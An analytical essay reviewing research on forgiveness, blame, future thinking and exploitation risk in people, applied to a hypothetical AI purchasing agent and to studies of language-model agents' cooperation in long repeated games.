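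Abstraction can also make a judgement harsher. In one of Huynh's examples, a partner forgot to feed the dog after work. The abstract version is "my partner is a forgetful person". Huynh considers this the more flexible interpretation, but it also turns one lapse into a character trait. Earlier experiments found that people judged hypothetical wrongs more severely when the wrongs were further away in time. Huynh, Yang and Grossmann suggest that people may distance themselves more easily from real conflicts than from imagined ones.

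A purchasing agent could likewise sum up its supplier's record as "one bad week in fifty" or as "unreliable". Both summaries leave out the order in which the two sides acted, which the agent needs to know to tell a feud from exploitation.

To test the explanation, Huynh subtracted the share of "I", "he" and "she" words from the share of "we" words and treated the result as a sign of an inclusive, abstract outlook. He then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In both studies, the pronoun score statistically accounted for part of both the fall in blame and the rise in growth. Among the students, using more "we" words and using fewer "I", "he" and "she" words both contributed. Among the adults, "we" words contributed nothing, and the effect on blame came from using fewer of the other pronouns.

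The adult result weakens the case for an inclusive outlook. It is hard to blame a partner in writing without using "he" or "she". A sentence like "she never listens to me" counts as blame and also lowers the pronoun score, so the score may measure blame itself rather than a cause of it. The published paper acknowledges that both measures came from the same texts, which makes them hard to separate.

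One rival explanation is that the instruction reminded students, who know their lives will look different in a year, that the relationship might not last and wasn't worth a quarrel. Two findings count against this. The adults showed much the same effects, though they had been with their partners for almost eight years on average, compared with just over one year for the students. And people in both groups gave similar answers when the researchers asked whether the relationship would still exist in a year. Participants may still have thought the quarrel would pass, which would reduce blame without changing how abstractly they saw it.

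Calmer feelings might also explain the drop in blame. Adults who wrote from the present reported reliving the original emotions more strongly than the other adults did (4.3 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale, *p* = .007). The students showed no such difference, but blame still fell among them. Unless they misjudged their own feelings, reduced emotion can't be the whole explanation.

Huynh also considered whether imagining the future might matter more than distance. To test this, he told both groups in the second study to look back at the conflict, and he concluded from the similar results that imagining the future was not responsible. But the future group still had to imagine the following year to look back from it. Future-tense words made up 4.2% of their texts, compared with 1.4% in the other group, so the new wording didn't separate the two explanations.

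Neither study recorded whether the blame was deserved, which is a bigger gap for someone deciding whether to trust a partner again. The adults rated how severe their conflict was, but these ratings were almost unrelated to how constructively they reasoned about it. Someone who stopped dwelling on one thoughtless evening and someone who overlooked years of lying could have received the same score. Huynh warns that more forgiveness and less blame may not help after "particularly flagrant violations". The partners took no part in the research, so they had no chance to make amends or take advantage of being forgiven.

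### Imagining the future and waiting for money

A much larger body of research uses episodic future thinking, which means vividly imagining a specific event in one's own future rather than merely knowing that it will happen. *Putting prospection into practice* (Brown and Stein, 2022) describes the usual procedure. A participant writes a few sentences about an event, such as a family reunion in three years, including details like the sunny park, the cousins and the grandmother's potato salad. The participant then keeps the scene in mind while making choices about money.

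The choices measure delay discounting, the fall in a reward's value as the wait for it grows. *Improvements in episodic future thinking methodology* (Hollis-Hansen, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2019) used a common version of the task. The participant chooses between $50 now and $100 in, for example, six months. The next immediate offer drops to $25 if the participant takes the $50 and rises to $75 if the participant waits. After six choices, the offers are close to the indifference point, the immediate sum that the participant values as much as the later $100. The task repeats this for other delays, from one day to two years.

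Researchers often summarise the indifference points by fitting a curve,

V = A/(1 + kD),

where V is the value today of an amount A that arrives after a delay D. A larger *k* means less patience. Someone who values $100 in six months at $50 today has a *k* of 1/6 per month, and the curve then puts the value of $100 in a year at about $33. A constant discount factor, as in the theory of repeated games, would put it at $25. The curve gives a higher value because it flattens out after a steep early fall.

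The alternative is to plot the values against the delays, with both scaled from 0 to 1, and measure the area under the line. An area of 1 means no discounting. For the person in the example, straight lines between the values at zero, six and twelve months give an area of about 0.58.

Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit, in *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, combined 174 results from 48 articles, with 3,882 participants. Most of the results concerned choices about money, and the rest concerned things such as food, alcohol and smoking. On average, episodic future thinking, or imagining the future, made choices more patient by 0.44 standard deviations. The average person who did it was therefore more patient than about 67% of the comparison group.

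The true effect may be smaller, because studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. Rösch and colleagues' tests for this bias gave conflicting results. One correction reduced the estimate to 0.30, which would put the average participant ahead of about 62% of the comparison group. The unpublished studies averaged 0.31, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. When Rösch and colleagues wrote, nobody had run a large replication with a plan registered in advance.

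The effect depended considerably on what people imagined. It was 0.52 for positive events, 0.18 for neutral ones, and slightly below zero for negative ones, though few studies had tested negative events. Brown and Stein describe conflicting evidence on these. In one experiment and its replication, imagining negative events such as a failed exam made students less patient, but in two other experiments, imagining negative events made people more patient. Nobody has a good explanation for the discrepancy.

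The evidence for episodic future thinking comes mostly from people looking forward to weddings and holidays, so it is much stronger evidence about pleasant anticipation than about foresight in general. This matters because an agent that expects to be cheated again is also thinking about the future.

People can also value the future even when they struggle to imagine it. Rösch and colleagues describe people with amnesia who have great difficulty imagining future events but discount delayed rewards no more steeply than others do. Prompts to imagine the future make other people more patient, but they don't have this effect on those with amnesia.

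Episodic future thinking may work in the opposite way to the exercise with the quarrel. Chen, Wang and Fan (2026) propose in *Episodic future thinking modulates delay discounting in individuals with problematic substance use* that it makes future events less abstract. Vividly picturing next year's holiday makes it feel closer, whereas viewing a quarrel from next year is supposed to make it feel more distant. Both effects could be real, since one concerns a reward and the other a grievance. But if the exercises do work in opposite ways, success with one is no reason to expect success with the other.

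### Comparison tasks and guesswork

An experiment on imagining the future needs a comparison group that does something similar without looking ahead. Hollis-Hansen and colleagues listed the comparison tasks in twenty earlier studies. The tasks included remembering the past day, imagining scenes from *Pinocchio* or a travel blog, and doing nothing in particular. Effect sizes ranged from 0.26 in the *Pinocchio* study to 1.40 in the travel-blog study. The choice of task can't explain all of this variation, because effect sizes ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 even among the three studies that used memories of the past day.

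Their own experiment compared imagined future events with recent memories and with descriptions of phone games that the participants had just played. The group that imagined the future was more patient than the other two, which didn't differ noticeably from each other. But each group had only 17 or 18 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between those two. The researchers also admitted only people who preferred $50 now to $75 in three months, and such people have more room to become patient.

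Vivid memories don't seem to be an adequate substitute for imagining the future. In three experiments in *A fragile effect* (Duff, Olsen and colleagues, 2024), people recalled happy events from their own past. In the first, the memories increased patience when it was measured by the area under the line but not by *k*. In the third, the memories had no effect compared with any of three other tasks, but imagining the future did have one.

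Participants might also guess what the researcher hopes to find and choose accordingly. Someone who has just written about a holiday next year and is then offered money now or money next year can probably work out the study's purpose. Rösch and colleagues rated how easily participants could have guessed the purpose of each study. The effect was largest, at 0.53, in the studies where guessing was hardest, so guessing probably doesn't explain the result. Brown and Stein agree about online studies but note that nobody knows whether this holds in laboratories and clinics.

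The experiments on quarrels have no comparable check. Participants read that some people adopt a future perspective on their conflicts and that they should do the same. Many people would take this as a hint to sound wise.

### Does the effect last or spread?

Some transfer does occur within the money task. *Mix and Match* (O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein, 2018) tested whether the imagined event has to take place at the same time as the delayed payment. In the study, 160 people imagined either future or recent events. The order was shuffled for some of them, so a participant might picture an event two years away while choosing between money now and money next week. The average area was 0.65 for the future group and 0.53 for the recent group, and shuffling made no detectable difference. This transfer is very narrow, because participants were still making the same kind of choice minutes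 after writing their descriptions.

The evidence is weaker for other kinds of choice. In Rösch and colleagues' analysis, episodic future thinking improved health-related choices by 0.57 standard deviations among people with problems such as obesity or addiction. Among everyone else, the effect on such choices was 0.13, which could easily be chance. Imagined events also worked better when they involved the delayed reward or its consequences (0.71) than when they were unrelated (0.39). The content of the imagined scene should have mattered less if the effect came from people becoming more far-sighted in general.

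A 24-week trial described by Brown and Stein shows how narrow the change can be. Overweight adults with early signs of diabetes regularly practised episodic future thinking alongside a weight-loss programme. They became more patient about money than the comparison group, but they didn't lose more weight or see a greater improvement in blood sugar. In another study, a week of daily practice changed neither patience nor eating. Researchers have done little work on how long any benefit lasts in everyday life.

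*Scoping review of episodic future thinking and delay discounting* (Dubois, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes episodic future thinking as a reliable way to reduce discounting, but cautions that it may be less effective for people whose ability to imagine the future is impaired. The review covers Alzheimer's disease, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder.

Even a change in patience would answer only part of the question about cooperation, because the money task involves no partner. A participant who waits will receive the later $100, whereas a supplier may exploit the agent's patience. Rösch and colleagues point out that a small, certain reward is sometimes a better choice than a large one that may never arrive.

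### Distance in negotiation

Marlone Henderson, Yaacov Trope and Peter Carnevale reported in 2006 that people negotiating about events further in the future were more willing to give way on the issues they cared least about in return for what they cared about most. Such trades can leave both sides better off. If a supplier cares most about being paid quickly and a buyer cares most about quality, both gain when the buyer pays sooner and the supplier provides better goods.

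Henderson later found something similar with physical distance. According to UT Austin's *Distance may be key in successful negotiations, new study shows* (2011), people negotiating from further apart concentrated more on their high-priority issues. Henderson again attributed this to distance making people think more abstractly, so that someone discussing a job offer considers why they want the salary or the health insurance. These negotiators were less forgiving than the people in the studies of quarrels. They became clearer about what they wanted and gave up only what mattered least to them.

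Distance in time can also make agreement easier for a less admirable reason. The Stanford Social Innovation Review (2004) describes negotiation experiments by Gerardo Okhuysen in which people argued less about how to share costs when those costs lay in the future. The article attributes this to people discounting the future heavily and underestimating how much they will mind when the time comes.

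These negotiators looked cooperative because they cared too little about the future. Suppose a supplier asks the purchasing agent to accept a price rise that starts next year. If the agent readily agrees, it may have worked out that the relationship is worth the higher price, or it may have given next year's costs too little weight. An evaluation that rewards smooth agreements would reward the agent in either case.

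### Imagining what could go wrong

*Pragmatic Prospection* (Baumeister, Vohs and Oettingen, 2016) argues that people think about the future in two stages. They first imagine what they want to happen, which makes their initial thoughts optimistic, and then work out how to bring it about. Someone who stops after the first stage has imagined a good outcome without planning how to reach it.

*Mental contrasting and conflict management in satisfied and unsatisfied romantic relationships* (Jöhnk, Sevincer and Oettingen, 2024) compared two ways of thinking about real conflicts. Some participants imagined the best result of resolving a conflict with their partner and then the main obstacle to it, which is called mental contrasting. Others imagined two good results and no obstacle. In theory, imagining the obstacle makes people try harder when they think they can overcome it and give up when they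 think they can't. Mental contrasting is closer to the foresight an agent needs than a general instruction to think about next year, because its effect is supposed to depend on the chance of success.

In the first experiment, 274 people in mostly happy relationships chose a conflict and reported on it again two weeks later. Those who had imagined an obstacle made more progress on conflicts they considered solvable than people who had imagined only good results. The advantage disappeared for the conflicts people considered most important, which also tended to be the most severe. In the second experiment, with 270 people in less happy relationships, imagining an obstacle led people to think more about their most important conflicts. The extra thinking may not have helped resolve those conflicts, and could even be a sign of brooding.

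Both experiments relied on self-reports, like the studies of quarrels, but followed the conflicts for two weeks instead of a few minutes. They are less useful for learning when people should give up. Participants had to name what "within you" stood in the way, so they named obstacles such as their own anger, and nothing prompted someone whose partner kept breaking promises to mention it. The first experiment also excluded three people who had ended their relationships, even though, under the theory, leaving may be a sensible response to a conflict that can't be solved.

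## When does forgiveness leave people open to exploitation?

Forgiving people is risky when they are likely to repeat the offence and lose nothing by repeating it. Some evolutionary psychologists think that people allow for this before they forgive by estimating the offender's relationship value (the net benefit they can expect from future dealings) and exploitation risk (the chance that the offender will harm them again).

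Billingsley and Losin (2017), in *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness*, describe forgiveness as a change in motivation in which the victim feels more goodwill towards the offender, or less desire to retaliate or keep away. Revenge can deter further harm, but it can also start a feud or end a relationship worth keeping. Forgiveness preserves the relationship, but without revenge as a deterrent, the victim needs another way to prevent the harm from happening again.

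### Value and risk

The estimated value of a relationship should matter most when the estimated risk of exploitation is low. Suppose that making up with a supplier would be worth 10 points to the purchasing agent if the supplier is honest. Doubling that to 20 adds 9 points to the expected gain when the supplier is 90% likely to be honest, but only 1 point when it is 10% likely.

Jeni Burnette and colleagues tested this in 2012 on more than 350 students in romantic relationships. They measured forgiveness by asking the students how they would respond to imagined betrayals and how they felt about the most damaging thing their partner had done in the past three months. Billingsley and Losin summarise the results.

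| Did it predict forgiveness? | Imagined betrayals | Real offence |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship value | no | yes |
| Exploitation risk | yes | yes |
| Combination of the two | yes | yes |

These results account for differences in empathy, commitment, general willingness to forgive, the severity of the offence and the time since it happened. Risk was the more dependable predictor. But the students rated their partners and their own forgiveness in the same study, and forgiving a partner may make that partner seem less of a risk.

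In an online experiment, Burnette's team also asked more than 400 people to think about someone of high or low value to them, and then about exploitative or harmless aspects of that relationship. People forgave most when the person's value was high and the risk of exploitation was low. In *Experimental evidence that apologies promote forgiveness by communicating relationship value*, Forster, Billingsley and colleagues (2021) caution that people may respond differently to imagined wrongs than to real ones. They also note that sixteen laboratories failed to reproduce a related finding that people became more forgiving when they focused on their commitment to a partner.

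In a study that followed 337 recently harmed people for three weeks, apologies and similar gestures were associated with higher estimates of the relationship's value and lower estimates of the risk of exploitation. Both estimates helped explain who forgave, but this time their combination explained nothing more. Billingsley, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptions of relationship value and exploitation risk*, likewise found that an offender's messages affect forgiveness partly through both perceptions.

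All of this concerns what victims believe about offenders. A victim can weigh value against risk sensibly and still misjudge the risk, so it also matters what offenders do after someone forgives them.

### Newlyweds who forgave

Psychologist James McNulty asked 135 newlywed couples to keep separate diaries for a week. In *Forgiveness increases the likelihood of subsequent partner transgressions in marriage*, he reports that spouses were more likely to record that their partner had behaved badly the day after they forgave them than the day after they did not. According to Live Science's *Why You Should Hold A Grudge Against Your Spouse*, the analysis covered 165 people, and bad behaviour was almost twice as likely after forgiveness.

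McNulty suggested that the unforgiven spouses were behaving well to get out of trouble. But most of the incidents were mild, such as nagging or disagreements. Mild incidents are the easiest to forgive and probably also the most likely to happen again the next day, which could produce the same pattern.

McNulty's longer study, *The dark side of forgiveness* (2011), followed newlyweds through their first four years of marriage. Spouses reported how forgiving they tended to be, and their partners reported their own psychological and physical aggression. Aggression towards the less forgiving spouses declined over the four years, while aggression towards the more forgiving ones stayed about the same. McNulty argues that anger, criticism and loneliness discourage people from offending again, and that forgiveness removes those consequences.

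Robert Enright and Richard Fitzgibbons dispute this in an extract from their book, published in the International Forgiveness Institute's *Shedding Light on "The Dark Side of Forgiveness"*. They object that the 72 couples answered only five hypothetical questions about forgiveness. One was about a spouse forgetting to post an important package, and only one, about an alleged affair, described something serious. The questionnaire also never defined forgiveness, so people who scored high may simply have been excusing bad behaviour. The institute's *Why You Cannot Always Trust the Scientific Data on Forgiveness* (2024) adds that forgiving doesn't require a victim to reconcile with the offender or give up on justice.

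The criticism is fair, but the danger remains. If the forgiving spouses in McNulty's study were really excusing their partners, the study is about what happens when offenders face no consequences, and an agent that keeps paying in full runs the same risk.

People can forgive and still impose consequences. Lacey and Pickard (2015), in *To Blame or to Forgive?*, take their model from clinics that treat people whose symptoms include harming others. Staff may temporarily suspend a patient from a therapy group, usually after a warning, but they do it with concern and without hostility. Lacey and Pickard want criminal courts to punish in the same spirit, while keeping the wrong "clearly in view". The purchasing agent could similarly withhold one payment after a bad delivery and then resume normal trade.

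The offender's character also matters. *Forgive and Forget, or Forgive and Regret?* (McNulty and Russell, 2016) reports a survey, an experiment, a four-year study and a two-week diary study. In all four, agreeable people offended less after their partners forgave them, while disagreeable people offended more. An earlier two-year study by McNulty found a similar split in how satisfied forgivers were with their marriages. More forgiving spouses stayed more satisfied than less forgiving ones if their partners rarely behaved badly, but became dissatisfied faster if their partners often did.

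A policy of forgiving everyone can look good or bad depending on who is in the sample. If most partners are agreeable, the average result will make forgiveness look good and hide what happens to people with disagreeable partners.

### The doormat effect

Forgiving can harm victims even if the offender never offends again. *The Doormat Effect* (Luchies, Finkel and colleagues, 2010) argues that forgiving strengthens people's self-respect and their sense of who they are if the offender has made amends, but weakens both if the offender has not. Making amends means accepting responsibility, apologising sincerely and trying to repair the damage.

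In one experiment, 44 students recalled a recent, unresolved wrong by someone close to them, then took a sham "forgiveness test" in which they sorted words and names as quickly as they could. The computer told them at random either that they had largely forgiven the person or that they hadn't. It also told them that the person had made stronger amends than either 83% or 17% of offenders. In another experiment, 247 students imagined that a romantic partner had told their secrets to a mutual friend. The story specified whether the partner made amends and whether the student forgave them.

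| Average score | No or weak amends: forgave | No or weak amends: didn't forgive | Strong amends: forgave | Strong amends: didn't forgive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sense of self, real wrong (1–9) | 5.40 | 7.45 | 7.00 | 6.00 |
| Clear sense of self, imagined wrong (1–7) | 3.69 | 4.65 | 4.77 | 4.57 |
| Self-respect, imagined wrong (1–7) | 3.34 | 4.50 | 4.65 | 4.30 |

Without proper amends, forgiving lowered the score in every row, and these drops are unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = .04, .001 and .001). With strong amends, forgiving raised the scores, but by too little to rule out chance. In the experiment with real wrongs, the feedback had no clear effect on self-respect.

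Luchies and colleagues also followed 58 students in dating relationships, who reported every two weeks for six months on anything upsetting their partners had done. After highly distressing incidents, those who forgave a partner who had made strong amends had a clearer sense of themselves (*p* = .01). But forgiving after weak amends did not detectably reduce either this clarity (*p* = .22) or self-respect (*p* = .59). When the researchers pooled these three studies, the harm from forgiving without amends was significant for both outcomes, and somewhat larger than the benefit of forgiving after amends.

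The evidence for harm comes mostly from students who imagined forgiving someone or were told by a computer that they had forgiven. Luchies and colleagues acknowledge that people imagining a betrayal may report how they think they should feel.

Their remaining study followed 72 newlywed couples for five years. Forgiving people with disagreeable spouses lost self-respect (*p* = .05), and forgiving people with agreeable spouses may have gained some (*p* = .07). This study probably isn't independent support for McNulty's findings on aggression, because he is one of the paper's four authors and both studies probably followed the same couples. Each used 72 newly married couples from Ohio and five imagined offences.

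A purchasing agent presumably has no self-respect to lose, but the importance of amends still applies to it. However, none of these four studies recorded whether the offenders who made amends later behaved better.

### Can a cheap apology buy trust?

To study how apologies work, Forster and colleagues recruited 971 people online and told each of them that they were in a group of four. Only one other member was real, and the two chatted for about ten minutes about increasingly personal topics. The participant then wrote a short essay on a social issue and received a scathing comment, staged by the researchers, that appeared to come from either their chat partner or a stranger in the group.

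Half the participants then got a message that began "i'm really sorry i was mean about your essay", followed by a dollar from the offender's bonus. The others got a remark about how much concentration the task took. Those who received the apology rated the offender's relationship value higher and were more forgiving. The effect on forgiveness was about twice as large when the insult came from a stranger as when it came from the chat partner, whom participants still valued more than the stranger after the insult.

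Participants could also choose to play the next game, a trust game, with either the offender or someone who had never harmed them. An apology made them somewhat more likely to choose the offender (*p* = .04), but because of a programming error, only 399 people got the choice.

The apology was scripted, so it carried no information about how the offender would behave in a trust game. It still changed people's estimates of the relationship's value and of how likely the offender was to exploit them. An apology and a dollar can therefore lead people to trust an offender who hasn't earned it. The experiment can't show whether the apology alone would have been enough, because everyone who received it also received the dollar. Nearly half the participants suspected something was wrong with the set-up, but their results didn't differ significantly from the others'.

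Responding this way may be reasonable, because in ordinary life an apology may well come more often from people who intend to do better. But once exploiters learn that apologising works, they can do it just as often as honest people, and an apology no longer helps tell the two apart.

Compensation is harder to abuse if it is large enough, and the agent can check the amount and ignore any note of regret that comes with it. Suppose the supplier cheats every other week and sends the agent 1 point each time. The supplier makes 4 points when it cheats and 3 when it doesn't, so it averages 3.5, which is still more than the 3 it would make by being honest. The agent averages 2. Before compensation, each instance of cheating gains the supplier 2 points and loses the agent 3, so compensation has to reach 2 points to remove the supplier's gain and 3 to cover the agent's loss.

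### Leniency and short memories

Forgiveness can be part of a successful strategy in repeated games even when some players are exploiters. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. Players could see their partner's move, but not whether the partner had intended it. Some participants always defected, but when the rewards were high enough to sustain cooperation, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning they let a first defection go, and many were also forgiving, meaning they tried to return to cooperation after punishing.

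A calculation suggests why leniency can still be worthwhile. Suppose that four partners in five play tit-for-tat, the fifth always defects, and one move in eight is the opposite of what the player intended. If the purchasing agent cooperates in the first round and its partner defects, the probability that the partner plays tit-for-tat falls from 80% to 36%.

If the agent forgives the defection, it loses 1 point against an always-defector but avoids a feud with a tit-for-tat player. Avoiding the feud is worth about 2.7 points if each round has a 7/8 chance of leading to another and nobody makes any more mistakes. Forgiving is therefore the better choice when the chance that the other player is playing tit-for-tat is above about 27%, as it still is after one defection. After a second defection in a row, that chance is below 8%, so the agent should retaliate.

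Forgetting is a cruder way to end retaliation. Ma and colleagues (2021) found that limited memory improved cooperation, but whether it helps a particular player depends on the partner. Suppose the agent remembers only the last ten weeks and withholds payment if they include a bad delivery. If the supplier makes one bad delivery and then ships good orders whatever the agent does, the agent forgets the bad one after ten weeks and starts paying again. If the supplier plays tit-for-tat, it responds to the withheld payments with more bad deliveries, so the agent always remembers a recent one and never resumes payment.

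Suppose the agent remembers only the last ten weeks and tolerates one bad delivery in that time. A supplier that cheats every tenth week will always appear to have failed just once, even though it cheats ten times in a hundred weeks. An honest supplier that botches one delivery in fifty would have at least ten bad deliveries in fewer than one in ten thousand hundred-week records. Forgetting old failures stops the agent from holding them against the supplier, but it also removes the evidence of cheating. An agent that keeps the full record has that evidence and can still decide to forgive.

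We can't tell from a high rate of cooperation whether a short memory is safe, because a group can cooperate most of the time both when it has forgotten its quarrels and when it is tolerating an occasional cheat.

### Cues an agent could use

People who forgive well seem to pay attention to what the offender does afterwards and what kind of person the offender has been. Billingsley and Losin list cues that feed into the estimates of value and risk. Many have counterparts in the purchasing agent's work, but a dishonest supplier can fake some of them much more easily than others.

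| Cue | What the agent could observe | What faking it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Past benefits and length of relationship | its own order records | months of honest trade |
| Future prospects | contracts and planned orders | promises of business that never comes |
| Severity of the offence | the size of its loss | hiding defects from inspection |
| Intent | the timing and order of bad deliveries | claiming an accident |
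| Regret | the wording of an apology | almost nothing |
| Compensation | the amount paid | the money itself |
| Reputation | other buyers' records, if they share them | false reviews or a new company name |

Intent is the hardest of these for the agent to judge. People can sometimes ask a mutual friend or watch the offender's face, while the agent may have only a list of deliveries and some messages. It can still check whether bad deliveries follow payments it withheld or come without provocation, and whether they cluster around the largest orders. Its best proxy for agreeableness is how the supplier behaved after earlier complaints.

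A valuable relationship can also lead the agent to overlook risk. If the supplier knows the agent expects years of profitable trade, it can cheat a little and count on the agent to stay rather than lose the rest. An agent that looks ahead needs to estimate the risk as carefully as the value, but Liu and colleagues didn't include talk of risk when they counted forward-looking words. Training on reasoning traces chosen by that count could teach an agent to estimate a relationship's value without considering whether its partner is about to exploit it.

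## Do AI agents hold on to past defections?

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against a partner that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. When they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in round three.

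Ten rounds are too few to show how a long record affects an agent. Liu and colleagues ran seven open-weight models through four games of up to 500 rounds. Before each move, an agent saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds (its history length). All the players in a game were copies of the same model with the same history length, except in one test that paired long histories with short ones. The researchers ran each combination three times.

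### Longer records, less cooperation

The prisoner's dilemma in these experiments used payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0 instead of the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the public goods game, each of three players keeps a point or puts it into a pot, which grows by half before all three share it equally. A contributor gets back only half of its own point, but if everyone contributes, each ends up with 1.5 points instead of 1. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points, and cooperating means claiming 5. If the claims differ, the lower claimant gets its claim plus 2 points, and the other player gets that same lower claim minus 2. In the trust game, each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, but one player can get 20 by defecting when the other cooperates.

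| Cooperation (%) by number of visible rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47 | 99 | 92 | 23 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0 | 73 | 75 | 23 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0 | 100 | 51 | 33 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 15 | 22 | 38 | 39 | 35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Agents usually cooperated little when they could see no history, which makes sense because a partner that can't see the last round can't reward or punish what happened in it. Showing them a single round often raised cooperation close to 100%, but showing them more rounds lowered it again.

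Liu and colleagues call a model-game combination "memory cursed" if cooperation doesn't stay at 95% or above, and they gave 18 of the 28 combinations that label. They didn't apply the threshold strictly, since they counted Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as stable in the trust game even though its cooperation dipped to 90%. The label covers both large and small drops. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92.1% to 20.6% as the number of past rounds it could see grew from two to eighty, while Mistral-7B's fell from 37.8% to 34.8% in the trust game. Cooperation fell by more than half in 11 of the 18 combinations.

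The models had the least trouble cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. Five of the seven cooperated in at least 99.9% of their moves at every history length of one round or more. But these scores aren't evidence of forgiveness, because an agent can't show forgiveness if its partner never defects.

Long records also made cooperation vary more between runs. With forty rounds visible, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34% cooperation in the traveler's dilemma over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. These figures are consistent with one run of almost constant cooperation and two with almost none. Liu and colleagues suggest that an early defection sets off retaliation, and that both then stay visible for dozens of rounds, prompting further defection.

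### Counting words about the future

To find out why some combinations stayed stable, Liu and colleagues counted forward-looking and history-following words in more than 378,000 reasoning traces. With eighty rounds visible, an average of 50.4% of the counted words were forward-looking in the stable combinations, compared with 34.0% in the others.

The researchers read this as a sign that stable agents consider the future. But their list of forward-looking terms includes "mutual benefit", "both get" and the stems of "mutual cooperation" and "reciprocate", all of which can describe how well things have gone so far. The researchers also sorted the combinations by how much the agents cooperated. Agents that cooperate tend to write about cooperation, so the ratio could differ between the two groups even if foresight had no effect.

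Liu and colleagues also counted suspicious words, such as "betray", "punish" and "risk", and cooperative ones, such as "trust", "mutual" and "forgive", in the models' traces. As the visible record grew from two rounds to eighty, suspicious words in GPT-OSS-20B's traces fell slightly, from 14.4 to 12.9 per thousand, while cooperative words fell from 35.6 to 15.3. The other four models in this comparison showed smaller changes, and none used suspicious words much more often.

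As the record of defections grew, the agents' reasoning traces contained less talk of what cooperation could bring. They did not contain more talk of betrayal, which they should have if the agents held grudges as people do. In round 500 of one public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B's entire reasoning was a restatement of the previous round's result, in which all three players had defected, and it then defected again. That looks more like copying than resentment. Language models are trained to continue text, and after eighty lines of defection, another defection is a likely continuation.

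### Replacing the record

A long record might harm cooperation because of its contents or because long prompts confuse models. To separate the two explanations, Liu and colleagues kept eighty rounds visible in the trust game but replaced all but the most recent with invented rounds of mutual cooperation.

| Cooperation (%) in the trust game | 2 real rounds only | 80 real rounds | 40 invented, 40 real | 78 invented, 2 real |
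|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 | 7 | 32 | 97 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45 | 2 | 12 | 88 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51 | 10 | 11 | 84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29 | 3 | 13 | 36 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 35 | 29 | 45 |

The prompts were equally long in the last three columns, so length can't explain the differences between them. All five models also cooperated more when they saw 78 invented rounds than when they saw only two real ones. A good record therefore makes these agents more trusting than no record would, so a long memory is not harmful in itself.

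The recovery was uneven, and most of it disappeared when half the record consisted of real rounds. In the traveler's dilemma, the researchers also tested invented records that mixed cooperation and defection in roughly the original proportions. With two real rounds visible, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time after an all-cooperative record and 3% after a mixed one. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated almost every time after either kind of record. But those two models had hardly ever defected in this game, so their mixed records would have contained almost no defections.

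The replacement experiment doesn't show whether the agents held grudges, because an agent without any would have reacted in the same way. After 78 good deliveries and two bad ones, a supplier is millions of times more likely to be the honest one that botches one delivery in fifty than the opportunist that cheats on one in four. An agent without grudges should therefore cooperate given that record, but it should still be cautious when the record is full of defections.

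### Deciding without writing anything down

Liu and colleagues then repeated the games but told the agents to give only a move, with no written reasoning. With eighty rounds visible, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, the same in seven and lower in four. The paper highlights the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation most. With reasoning, cooperation fell from 100% to 6.9% for Llama-3.3-70B in the trust game, from 85% to 8% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the traveler's dilemma, and from 100% to 50% for Mistral-7B in the public goods game.

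The exceptions are also large. Gemma-3-12B never contributed in the public goods game without reasoning, but contributed 53% of the time with it. Without reasoning, a model seems to make its default move, which isn't always cooperation.

The results with three rounds visible look wrong. Without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B contributed 79% of the time at that history length and 0% at every other, compared with 71% when it reasoned first. Several other models' no-reasoning figures also jump towards their with-reasoning results at exactly three rounds, so some runs may be under the wrong heading. The results for eighty rounds don't have this problem.

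A more basic limitation of the experiment is that the two versions of each agent didn't face the same history. Without reasoning, both copies of Llama-3.3-70B cooperated from the start of the trust game, so neither had a defection to respond to. With reasoning, they defected on each other and then had to respond. The two versions may therefore differ in how readily they defect first, not in how readily they forgive. A better test would show both versions the same history of defections and compare their next moves.

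### Grudges, misreadings and sound decisions

Lower cooperation doesn't prove that an agent is holding a grudge, because it can be correct to stop cooperating after real defections. For example, GPT-4 looked unforgiving against a partner that Akata and colleagues designed to defect in the first round and then cooperate whatever GPT-4 did. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting in the nine remaining rounds earns 45 points, and forgiving the partner earns 27. When the researchers told GPT-4 exactly how this partner would play, it defected in all ten rounds, which maximised its points. They acknowledge that defecting can be optimal when players know how many rounds there will be.

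The agents in Liu and colleagues' games had better reasons to cooperate, since another round was 99% likely and their partners could respond. Once both copies were defecting, each was right that the other kept defecting, but neither could tell why. A tit-for-tat player and an always-defector look identical during a run of mutual defection, because both answer a defection with a defection. If an agent starts such a run thinking there is a 10% chance that its partner plays tit-for-tat, it should still think so 200 rounds later. With a 99% chance of another round, cooperating for two rounds as a test is worthwhile in the paper's prisoner's dilemma if the chance of tit-for-tat is above about 2%, and the threshold is lower in the trust game. When Gemma-3-12B decided in round 256 to keep defecting because its opponent's behaviour was "unwavering", it treated the run of mutual defection as much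 stronger evidence than it was.

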